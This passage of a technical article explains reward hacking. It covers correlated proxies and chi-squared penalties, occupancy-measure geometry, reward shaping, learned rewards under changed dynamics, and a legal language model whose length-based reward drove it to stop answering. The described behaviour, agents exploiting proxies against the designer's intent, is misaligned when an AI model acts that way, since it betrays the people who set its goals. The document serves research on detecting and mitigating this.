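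A correlation therefore describes a proxy together with a particular way of behaving, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy relative to a base policy. To state their definition exactly, take each reward, subtract its average under the base policy and divide by its standard deviation under the base policy. Call the results z_P for the proxy and z_R for the intended reward. The proxy is r-correlated if

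r = Σ d_base(s, a) × z_P(s, a) × z_R(s, a)

is greater than zero. Here d_base is the base policy's occupancy measure, scaled so that its entries add up to one. Reward hacking occurs, on their definition, when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less intended reward than the base policy.

The definition also covers rewards learned from data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the intended reward's variance, measured on the base policy's behaviour, then r is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 10% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. This guarantee applies only to the behaviour that produced the data.

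### How far a correlation can carry a new policy

A designer who knows r can work out how much the intended return could suffer when the agent moves away from the base policy. The first step is to split the intended reward into a part that the proxy predicts and a remainder u:

z_R = r × z_P + √(1 − r²) × u

The variable u represents everything the designer wants that the proxy doesn't reflect, such as the comfort of a driver stuck on the ramp. Under the base policy, u has a mean of zero, a variance of one and no correlation with the proxy.

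Now average both sides over the states and actions that a new policy visits. All the standardised quantities average zero under the base policy, so their new averages are gains over it:

intended gain = r × proxy gain + √(1 − r²) × (new average of u)

The proxy gain is observable. The new average of u is not, but it can't become very negative unless the new policy behaves very differently from the base policy. The usual measure of that difference is the chi-squared distance between the two occupancy measures:

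χ² = Σ [d_new(s, a) − d_base(s, a)]² / d_base(s, a)

Since u averages zero under the base policy, its new average equals Σ [d_new − d_base] × u. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two lists of numbers, shows that this sum can't be lower than −√χ². Therefore

intended gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)

If the new policy spends all its time on states and actions that made up half of the base policy's time, in the same proportions as before, χ² is 1. If they made up only a fifth, χ² is 4.

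If the correlation is 0.8, the square root of 1 − 0.8² is 0.6. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation at a distance of 1, the intended gain is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the new policy must be better than the base policy. At a distance of 4, the bound is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the intended return may have fallen even though the proxy improved by the same amount.

Laidlaw and colleagues split the proxy instead of the intended reward, which leads to a slightly different bound:

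intended gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper one by working out the worst intended reward that is consistent with the correlation:

intended gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

| Lower limit on the intended gain | χ² = 1 | χ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple bound derived above | 0.20 | −0.40 |
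| Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.80 | −0.24 |

The sharper bound depends on the direction the policy moved as well as the distance. In the first column, a proxy gain of 1 is the most that any policy could achieve at that distance, so the policy must have moved towards highly rewarded states in exact proportion to their proxy reward, which leaves u unchanged on average. In the second column, most of the movement did not increase the proxy reward, so it may have harmed whatever the proxy omits.

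None of these formulas includes the size of the network or the length of training, so they apply equally to a very capable agent as long as its occupancy measure stays close to the base policy's. But that condition soon fails for the blocked ramp. Suppose human-like drivers spend one ten-thousandth of their time in such situations and the new policy spends all its time there. Then χ² is 9,999, and with r = 0.8 the simple bound allows the part of the intended reward that the proxy misses to fall by about 60 standard deviations.

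If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee, because the correlation does not restrict the intended reward for that behavior.

### Training with a penalty for unfamiliar states

The bound suggests a training method. Laidlaw and colleagues reward the agent for the proxy return minus a penalty on its distance from the base policy:

proxy return − λ × √χ², with λ = σ_P × √(1 − r²)

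where σ_P is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. Nobody can list every state in a realistic simulator, so they train a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the base policy. From its output, they estimate how much more often the agent visits each one.

Language-model developers already use a related penalty, but it usually compares the probabilities of actions rather than the states they lead to. In a task with many steps, the effects of small changes in action can add up. If an agent's chance of leaving a safe state rises from 1% to 2% per step, its chance of leaving within 100 steps rises from 63% to 87%. In the glucose simulation, doses slightly smaller than the base policy's eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty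 on action probabilities alone can't, in general, guarantee that a higher penalised proxy return means a higher intended return. Pan and colleagues' detectors also compared actions, so they could have the same weakness.

The chi-squared distance is also more sensitive to rare behaviour than the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure developers usually use. If a policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the base policy does, the KL penalty for that visit grows with the logarithm of this ratio, about 7, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the full 1,000.

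Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and on a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The grid's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table gives each method's median intended return across five agents, at the best penalty strength for that method.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on intended reward |
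|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Agents trained on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy in all four tasks, while agents trained with the chi-squared penalty did better than it in every one. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the penalized agents achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the intended reward. In the pandemic task they achieved only about 11%, so the penalty prevented most of the possible improvement as well as the harm.

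In a fifth task, a language model maximised the score from a small reward model, while a larger reward model stood in for the intended reward. For single responses, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visited states. The intended score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty.

These results depend on the strength of the penalty. In the traffic task, a quarter of the best strength gave a median return of −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength by looking at the intended reward, but Liu and colleagues object that a designer who needs a proxy usually can't do that.

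The best penalty strength in the traffic, glucose and tomato tasks was 0.2 × σ_P. The formula gives this value only for a correlation of about 0.98. If the proxies' correlations were lower, the successful penalties were weaker than the guarantee requires. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the penalty is useful than that the guarantee explains why it works.

When Liu and colleagues repeated some of the experiments, the penalised agents still visited states and actions that the base policy never reached. The second network had been trained too little to estimate the distance accurately, and training it more thoroughly reduced these visits. The researchers also trained agents directly against the worst intended reward consistent with the correlation. These agents had better worst-case returns than those trained with the original penalty, and remained competitive on the actual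 intended reward. But the worst-case figures exclude runs that went outside the base policy's experience. Liu and colleagues report the time spent there separately, because the worst case has no limit in those states.

A distance penalty can help only if the harmful policy is sufficiently farther from the base policy than the better policy is. Suppose a safe policy earns a proxy return of 0 at a distance of 0, a better policy earns 1 at a distance of 1, and a harmful one earns 2. If the harmful policy is at a distance of 3, any penalty between 0.5 and 1 per unit of distance ranks the better policy first. If the harmful policy is at a distance of only 1.5, no penalty does, because ranking the better policy above the harmful one requires a penalty above 2, and any penalty above 1 ranks the safe policy above the better one.

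*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that this problem is common in small grid tasks. For each of ten random seeds, the experimenters compared a safe initial policy, a policy trained on the flawed reward and a policy trained on the intended reward. They checked whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the intended reward first. With the chi-squared distance and agents that usually took the action they valued most, such a strength existed for 60% of seeds in one task, 40% and 30% in two others, and none in the fourth.

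That test considers only three fixed policies, and penalised training might produce a fourth that is better than the safe one. Still, the test helps explain why the choice of base policy matters so much. In the tomato grid, Laidlaw and colleagues made their base policy by training an agent on the intended reward and then adding a 10% chance of random actions, so excellent behaviour was already close to the base policy. Designers who have only a mediocre base policy may have to choose between a penalty that permits the harmful policy and one that rules out the good policy.

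### When the traffic itself changes

The guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same. Suppose traffic becomes heavier after training, and the gaps on the highway become too short for a cautious driver. A car that drives exactly like the base policy may now wait on the ramp for many minutes. Its commutes become longer, even though its distance from the base policy was zero in training and the bound therefore allowed no loss.

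The inequality would still hold if χ² measured the distance from the base policy's occupancy measure in the old traffic to the car's occupancy measure in the new traffic. The derivation uses only two sets of frequencies and two fixed reward functions, so it doesn't matter why the frequencies differ. But the training penalty limited only the distance between two policies in the old traffic, not how far a change in traffic could shift the car's occupancy measure. If the new conditions put the car in states that the base policy never encountered, the distance between the old and new occupancy measures is infinite.

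A designer could rerun the base policy in the new traffic and measure the correlation there. The correlation may be much weaker, or even negative if human-like drivers now often get stuck on the ramp while the highway cars speed past. Measuring it also requires some access to the intended reward, which may be hard to obtain if that is why the designer chose a proxy. And even if the correlation holds, the guarantee is only relative to the base policy, which may perform badly in heavier traffic.

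## Which reward differences each kind of shift can expose

A guarantee that covered every policy in the old traffic can fail when traffic gets heavier. To work out which reward differences each kind of shift can expose, it helps to consider everything an agent could do in one environment, then what it could do after the environment changes.

### The polytope of achievable occupancy measures

An occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action, so each policy corresponds to a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many points in the space are impossible to achieve. An agent spends time in a state only if it starts there or arrives from somewhere, so every achievable measure satisfies the following equation for each state s′:

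Σₐ d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) × τ(s′ | s, a)

Here μ(s′) is the chance of starting in s′, τ(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s, and the second sum runs over all states and actions. No frequency can be negative.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the points meeting these conditions form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, like a triangle or a cube but often with many more dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. An environment with 100 states and four actions has about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies, too many to list, but the shape is still useful for reasoning.

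The equation depends on the initial states and the dynamics, but not on the agent, so more training or a larger network can only move the agent within the polytope. Changing the initial states or the dynamics changes the polytope itself, and an unchanged policy may end up at a point that no policy could have reached before. A change in observations can also move the agent, but it does not change the polytope.

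Since the return is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward, each reward function is a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and moving in that direction raises the return at a constant rate. Comparing two rewards therefore means comparing two directions within the shape that limits how far the agent can move along each.

### How optimization can turn a corner

Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of three routes, A, B or C, and the run then ends. Its occupancy measure consists of the probabilities of the three routes, which add up to one, so the achievable points form a triangle. The proxy rewards for the routes are 3, 2 and −5, and the intended rewards are 1, 2 and −3. Route C has the lowest reward under both, but A has the highest proxy reward and B has the highest intended reward.

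The robot starts by choosing at random and then changes its probabilities in whatever way raises the proxy return fastest. At first it moves probability from C to both A and B, which also raises the intended return. When the probability of C reaches zero, the robot is at an edge of the triangle. It can then raise the proxy return only by moving probability from B to A, which lowers the intended return.

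| Probabilities of A, B and C | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.53, 0.47, 0 | 2.53 | 1.47 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards by the angle between them after projecting both onto the polytope. The projection removes differences that can't affect any comparison between policies. For example, adding 10 to the reward for every route would change the direction of the reward vector, but it would raise every policy's return by the same 10. A projected angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The robot's two rewards are about 17.5° apart.

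If the angle between the two rewards is below 90° and the agent starts in the interior of the polytope, the intended return always rises at first. The path has to bend when it reaches the boundary, and the intended return can fall along the new stretch only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the boundary. For the robot, that second angle is only about 6.6°, because the proxy points almost straight at the edge.

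In a larger polytope, the path hits one boundary after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return never rises faster after a turn than before it, so the path meets each successive boundary at an angle closer to perpendicular, and the intended return becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues. On some paths, however, the intended return keeps rising through many turns.

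To measure how often the true return falls as a policy optimizes a proxy, the researchers generated grid mazes, cliffs, decision trees and environments with random dynamics, the largest with 512 states. In each environment they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in ten proportions to make proxies at different angles to the true reward. They then computed policies that favoured the proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true return was lower at full optimization than at some earlier point. The environment stayed fixed within each run, so every fall was caused by the change in policy.

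This percentage includes very small falls, which were much more common than large ones, and it depends on how the experimenters sampled the rewards. Designers don't choose proxies at random, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. The comparisons between runs are more informative. Falls were larger when the angle between the rewards was larger, and slightly smaller for agents that discounted the future heavily. The number of states made no significant difference, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to tiny environments.

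### Stopping before the fall, and what it costs

If a designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, there is a point up to which optimization is safe for every intended reward within that angle. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop before the first step for which

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the projected proxy

The distance is the straight-line distance between the two occupancy measures. When the proxy return rises steeply over that distance, the return under any reward at a small angle to the proxy must also rise. When it rises only slowly, the occupancy measure is moving almost perpendicular to the proxy reward, and the return under some reward within that angle could be falling.

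The robot's proxy has a length of √(3² + 2² + 5²), or about 6.16, so the threshold is 1.85 when θ = 17.5°. The proxy return rises by 6.16 per unit of distance on the way to the edge of the triangle, but by only 0.71 along the edge, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops the robot at the edge, where the intended return is 1.47, instead of letting it continue until the intended return falls to 1.

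But suppose the intended reward is 2, 1 and −3, so that A really is the best route. This reward is only 4.3° from the proxy. A designer who knows only that the angle is at most 17.5° would still stop at the edge, where the intended return is 1.53, even though continuing would raise it to 2. The rule reduces the intended return here by as much as it increased it in the other case. With a bound of 4.3°, the threshold would have been 0.46 and the robot would have continued.

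In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward but gave up a lot of achievable reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in the environments with random dynamics to about 44% in the cliff environments. Losses varied widely between runs, and the median with random dynamics was only about 0.1%.

The rule needs a correct bound on the angle. If the bound is too small, the true return may fall as much as it would without the rule. Estimating the angle requires some access to the intended reward, and the occupancy measure takes a lot of computation in a large environment. The chi-squared guarantee for the traffic controller also limits how far a policy can move, but it relies on a correlation measured under one base policy instead of an angle that applies to all policies.

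Karwowski and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the intended reward when training reaches the stopping point. The designer could then correct the proxy, reduce θ and let training continue. That seems a better use of the rule than accepting the loss, because the remaining uncertainty about the reward starts to matter at the stopping point.

### A button and a lamp

The angle between two rewards depends on the environment's dynamics, because the dynamics determine the polytope onto which the rewards are projected. Changing the dynamics can therefore move the angle from one extreme to the other.

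An agent stands in a room with a button and a lamp. It can press the button, which lights the lamp, or wait, which leaves the lamp dark. The run then ends, and there is no discounting. The proxy reward is 1 for pressing the button, and the intended reward is 1 for a lit lamp.

If the agent presses with probability x, its return is x under both rewards. The achievable occupancy measures form a line segment between "always press" and "never press", and both rewards increase in the same direction along it, so the projected angle is 0°. No policy can separate these rewards, so making the agent more capable or training it longer won't expose the difference between them.

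Now an electrician reverses the wiring so that the lamp lights only if nobody presses the button. The proxy return is still x, but the intended return is 1 − x. The two rewards point in opposite directions along the new line, so the angle between them is 180°. An agent that learned to press the button gets the full proxy return and leaves the lamp dark.

Cutting the wire would show less, because no policy could then light the lamp. The room would not be a distinguishing level, just as a maze is not one when walls seal off the cheese. A tester who saw the intended return fall from 1 to 0 might blame the agent's goal, although an agent with the right goal would also score 0.

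Suppose instead that the original wiring stays in place and the room has always had a hidden switch behind a panel. Reaching the switch takes a long series of correct moves, and one mistake ends the run with no reward. The switch cuts the lamp's power and frees the button's spring, so the agent can press the button three times instead of once. An agent does better to ignore the switch and press once if it reaches the switch in fewer than a third of its attempts. Above that rate, it earns a higher proxy return by using the switch, and the lamp goes dark. The dynamics are the same as before because the switch's position is part of the state.

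| Room | Proxy return of a perfect button-presser | Its intended return | Best possible intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed wiring | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut wire | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original wiring with a hidden switch | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The hidden switch added new policies to the polytope, but the agent chose them because of the extra presses. If the switch only cut the power, an agent rewarded for pressing the button would gain nothing by reaching it. Some policies would then earn the full proxy return and leave the lamp dark, but a more skilled agent would have no more reason to prefer them. A more capable agent can expose a difference between two rewards only if it can reach where they differ and going there increases its proxy return.

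### Potential-based shaping

Some differences between rewards make no difference to which policy is best in any environment. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice known as shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

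γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the potential of every state after the first cancels. It is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount factor, when the agent leaves. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The policy has no influence on s₀, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount.

This argument holds for any initial states and dynamics. Different initial states change the amount, but it is still the same for every policy. Different dynamics change which states the agent passes through, but the potentials still cancel. Neither a better policy nor a changed environment can expose the difference between two rewards that differ only in this way. The same is true if one reward is the other multiplied by a positive number.

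Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other kind of addition may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. They trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. For example, a designer might add 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away from it. An agent could then collect any amount of reward by stepping back and forth. With a potential, the step away would subtract as much as the step forward had added, apart from discounting. The agent can step back and forth in the original environment, so a better policy could discover this behaviour there.

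The cancellation is exact only if the run continues forever or ends in a state whose potential is zero. If the run is cut off after n steps, a term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, which depends on the agent's final state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a final state whose potential is 10, this term is about 5.9 after 5 steps and 0.7 after 25. An agent scored on short runs could raise its return by ending them in states with high potential.

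Equal rankings also don't guarantee equal results from training. Shaping can speed up learning, so an agent whose training ends before it reaches the optimum may have a different policy with shaping than without it.

Karwowski and colleagues' geometry also shows why shaping is harmless. The directions perpendicular to the polytope, which the projection removes, are exactly the average rewards that potentials produce. But these averages depend on the dynamics, so the button and lamp example can look like shaping until the wiring changes. If the lit lamp has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping moves the intended reward one step earlier, so the agent gets 1 for arriving at a lit lamp and nothing for being there. Under the original wiring, the agent arrives at a lit lamp exactly when it presses the button, so this reward is the same as the proxy in every run.

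After the electrician's visit, the reward for arriving at a lit lamp favours waiting, because it depends on where the agent ends up, while the reward for pressing still favours pressing, because it depends only on the action. Shaping computed from the states the agent actually reaches is therefore safe. But a table of action rewards worked out under the old dynamics can stop being valid shaping when the dynamics change.

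### Unreachable states and uncertain outcomes

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts rewards into equivalence classes. Two rewards belong to the same class if they would produce exactly the same data, such as the same expert behaviour or the same comparisons between runs, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. Two rewards may be equivalent in one environment and not in another.

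The simplest case is a reward difference in states that no policy can reach, such as a room behind a locked door. Unlocking the door changes the dynamics and could expose the difference, as could starting the agent inside the room. A more capable policy can't expose it while the door remains locked.

A less obvious case arises when the same action can have several outcomes. Suppose an agent can pull a lever that sends a ball into a left or a right cup with equal probability. The intended reward is 1 wherever the ball lands. The proxy gives 2 for the left cup and 0 for the right, so its average is also 1. If the agent leaves the lever alone, both rewards give 0.5. The agent can choose whether to pull the lever but not where the ball goes, so every policy has the same expected return under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues call this difference S′-redistribution, because it redistributes reward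 among the possible next states without changing the average.

If someone tilts the table so that the ball goes right 90% of the time, pulling the lever is worth 0.2 under the proxy but still 1 under the intended reward. An agent that maximizes the proxy now leaves the lever alone and earns 0.5 instead of 1. Only a change in the dynamics can reveal this difference, because a change in the initial states would leave the average reward for each action the same.

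Skalse and colleagues prove that such differences can have almost any effect after the dynamics change. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any values for the actions whose outcomes have changed, some reward matches the true one on average under the old dynamics and gives exactly those values under the new ones. A method that learns the reward only from average outcomes can't rule that reward out, so it can't guarantee anything about those actions.

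The theorem places no limit on how extreme the rewards can be, which matters when the change is small. Suppose the tilt only moves the ball's chance of going right from 50% to 51%. To make pulling the lever worth −100 under the new dynamics, the proxy would have to give about 5,051 for the left cup and −5,049 for the right. If rewards must stay between −10 and 10, this tilt could lower the average from 1 to 0.82 at worst. A designer who can justify a limit on the rewards therefore has some protection against small changes in the dynamics, but not against large ones.

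The result also requires a reward that depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. Such a reward can still fail under transfer, as the reward for pressing the button did.

Sometimes a designer can detect redistribution without changing anything. The two rewards for the ball have the same average but score individual runs differently. Someone who could score single runs by the intended reward would notice that the proxy gives 2 for the left cup when it should give 1. Skalse and colleagues show that exact scores for complete runs rule out all differences except those in unreachable parts of the environment and potential-based shaping that adds nothing to a run's total.

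### States that are reachable but unvisited

Other reward differences concern states that an agent could reach but hasn't. A changed environment can expose these differences by starting the agent in such a state or moving it into one, as when ice made the agents in the coloured maze slide onto the other path. A more capable policy can expose them by reaching such a state itself, as the traffic controller did when it blocked the ramp.

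Whether greater capability will have this effect depends on how the designer arrived at the proxy. Suppose the designer inferred it by watching an expert who always behaves optimally. Skalse and colleagues show that the expert's behaviour reveals very little about the rewards in places the expert never goes. It does limit the reward for entering those places. If the expert always walks past a side room, the inferred reward can give 100 for being in the room only if it also subtracts more than 100 for going through the door. Otherwise, an agent maximizing the inferred reward would enter the room, which the expert never did.

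An agent that starts in the corridor and maximizes this reward perfectly will walk past the room, as the expert did, so training a less skilful agent to optimize better brings its behaviour closer to the expert's. An agent that starts inside the room avoids the penalty at the door and may stay to collect the 100. Changing the starting point can therefore expose an error that better optimization would never reveal in the original environment.

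A proxy that someone judged by ordinary, imperfect behaviour has no such protection. Human drivers don't maximize average speed, so although they never block the ramp, blocking it could still earn more under that proxy. Similarly, a clumsy agent stays away from the hidden switch whether or not the proxy makes it valuable, so its behaviour doesn't show how the proxy values the switch.

It can also be hard to tell whether a state is unreachable or only difficult to reach. After a thousand failed attempts, the hidden switch would look much like a switch behind a locked door. If developers classify the hidden switch as unreachable, they will conclude that only a change in the environment could cause trouble, when a slightly better agent could also cause it by finding the switch.

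| How the two rewards differ | Can a better policy separate them? | Can a changed environment separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | No | No, if someone computes it from the states actually reached |
| Rewards in unreachable states | No | Yes, if the change makes them reachable |
| Redistribution among possible outcomes of an action | No | Yes, if the dynamics change, but not through initial states alone |
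| Rewards in reachable but unvisited states | Yes, if the proxy makes the states worth visiting | Yes |

Two rewards can also differ in states and actions the agent already visits, such as the three routes. A designer with access to both returns could notice those differences from the start, although the returns may rise together for a long time before a better policy makes them diverge.

### Reusing a learned reward in an altered maze and body

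*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) tests what happens to a learned reward when the dynamics change. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the method may, for example, find a reward for pressing the button when the expert cared about the lamp.

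In one example with three states, action a leads from the middle state to state A, and action b leads to state B. Returning to the middle from A earns 1 and returning from B earns −1, so the expert keeps choosing a. A reward of 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b would also explain this behaviour perfectly. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent trained on this inferred reward still chooses a, goes to B and loses 1 on every round trip.

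Their remedy is to learn the shaping separately and throw it away. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent trains to make its behaviour look like the expert's. The classifier's score for each step has the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The part with h has the same form as potential-based shaping, so it can absorb whatever guidance was specific to the original environment. Fu and colleagues keep only g as the reward. Because g depends on the state alone, it can't contain instructions such as "turn left here". For comparison, they also trained a version in which g could depend on the action.

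In the first transfer test, an agent had to reach a target in a maze. The expert went around the left side of a wall, and the experimenters then moved the wall so that the agent could only get past on the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant had learned to run, and the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both cases they trained a new policy on the learned reward in the altered environment, so behavior learned in the old environment could not explain a failure. They also tried GAN-GCL, an older method of inferring rewards, and GAIL, which copies the expert's policy without learning a reusable reward.

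| What the agent used in the altered environment | Maze score | Ant score |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Fu and colleagues' method, reward depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Fu and colleagues' method, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward depends on state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward depends on state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
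| Policy copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward. The rewards that depended on actions encouraged the agent to follow the expert's old path, which the wall now blocked. In the ant task, the state-only reward was the only learned reward that got the robot moving forwards. The robot turned to face the right way and crawled on its hind legs, but it scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward.

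In the original environment, the standard ant task with all four legs working, the version that could depend on actions scored 1,238.6 and the state-only version scored 1,089.3. A developer choosing between them by these scores would have picked the one that failed to transfer.

Restricting the reward to states wasn't enough by itself, since GAN-GCL failed with and without the restriction. Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to GAN-GCL learning poorly even in the original tasks. The scores are averages over only five runs, in two tasks that the experimenters chose to test the method.

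Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if the true reward is also state-only and the original environment links its states closely enough. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a different condition on the original dynamics for an agent that hardly discounts the future. This condition is based on the rank of the transition probability matrix.

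Assuming that the true reward depends only on the state is restrictive, because people often care about how an agent does something as well as where it ends up. On a simulated running task without transfer, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the version that could use actions scored 1,839.8, perhaps because the true reward depended partly on actions. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, criticize the restriction because it ignores how an agent acts. Their method lets the reward depend on a compressed description of states and actions, trained to contain as little information about the dynamics as possible.

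### Watching the expert in more than one environment

Another remedy is to change the environment while the expert can still demonstrate. An expert who wants the lamp lit will press the button under the original wiring and wait under the reversed wiring, while an expert who wants to press the button will press it under both. Even the cut wire would help, because an expert who cares only about the lamp would have no reason to prefer pressing to waiting.

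How much a second environment helps depends on how different it is from the first. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the difference between two sets of dynamics by an angle, and proves that a reward learned from two experts transfers better to a new environment when the angle between their dynamics is larger. A reward learned from only one expert, with no restriction on its form, isn't guaranteed to transfer exactly even to dynamics very close to the original.

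Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it matters which environments the learner requests them in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first requests demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn. Once its reward estimate is good enough, it requests demonstrations under the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for transfer. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

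The method can learn only what the available environments reveal. If every set of dynamics on the list has the original wiring, no number of demonstrations will show whether the expert's goal concerns the button or the lamp. Villin and colleagues' guarantee for dynamics outside the list therefore includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove. The expert must also be good at the task under each set of dynamics, because any shortfall in the expert's behaviour adds to the error. For example, a person who hasn't noticed the new wiring will keep pressing the button, and the learner will conclude that pressing was the goal.

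## Language models in 2025 and 2026: both shifts in one kind of system

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far such training can go before it does harm. Human judgements were too expensive to collect, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies. They defined the distance d between a policy and its starting point as the square root of the KL divergence. Under best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one, the true reward followed the curve d × (α − βd). Under reinforcement learning it followed d × (α − β log d), where, as in the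 first curve, the constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, and larger proxies had a smaller β, which makes the fall later and gentler. They chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held for up to 60,000.

### A legal model that stops answering

The true reward doesn't always rise before it falls. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions about subjects such as hearsay and jurisdiction. Their proxy reward was a weighted sum of the standardized counts of citations, legal terms and words in each response, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. It didn't depend on whether the answer was right. They also recorded a true reward, not used in training, of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

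During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. However, the model's performance on 320 test questions got much worse.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong answers | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| No answer in the required form | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| Average true reward | 0.10 | 0.035 |

The true reward barely changed because a model that guesses earns about as much as one that doesn't answer. A designer who monitored only the true reward would have missed the collapse, even though it measured correctness.

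The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response, and its instructions were to put the answer last. But the proxy rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. Responses grew from an average of 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so many of them probably reached the limit before giving the answer.

Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Testing it with a higher limit would help settle this. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. But the 66% is based on only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set the trained model got just one of its five answers right.

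The shift was policy-induced, because the kinds of question and the token limit stayed the same. The training reward was clearly at fault. As with the traffic controller, the training included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but the penalty didn't prevent the collapse.

However, this is a weak example of optimization breaking a positive correlation, because the reward may not have been positively correlated with correctness to begin with. Before training, responses that scored higher on a similar measure of legal style were slightly less likely to be correct. The reward may therefore not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy, which requires a positive correlation under ordinary behaviour. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, with no sign of the initial rise that Gao and colleagues observed.

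Adding a small reward for correctness wouldn't necessarily have fixed the problem. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under the proxy, while the average response late in training scored about 1.0. The correctness reward would have had to be more than 2 points for a short correct answer to score as well as a long response with no answer.

### More training and larger models

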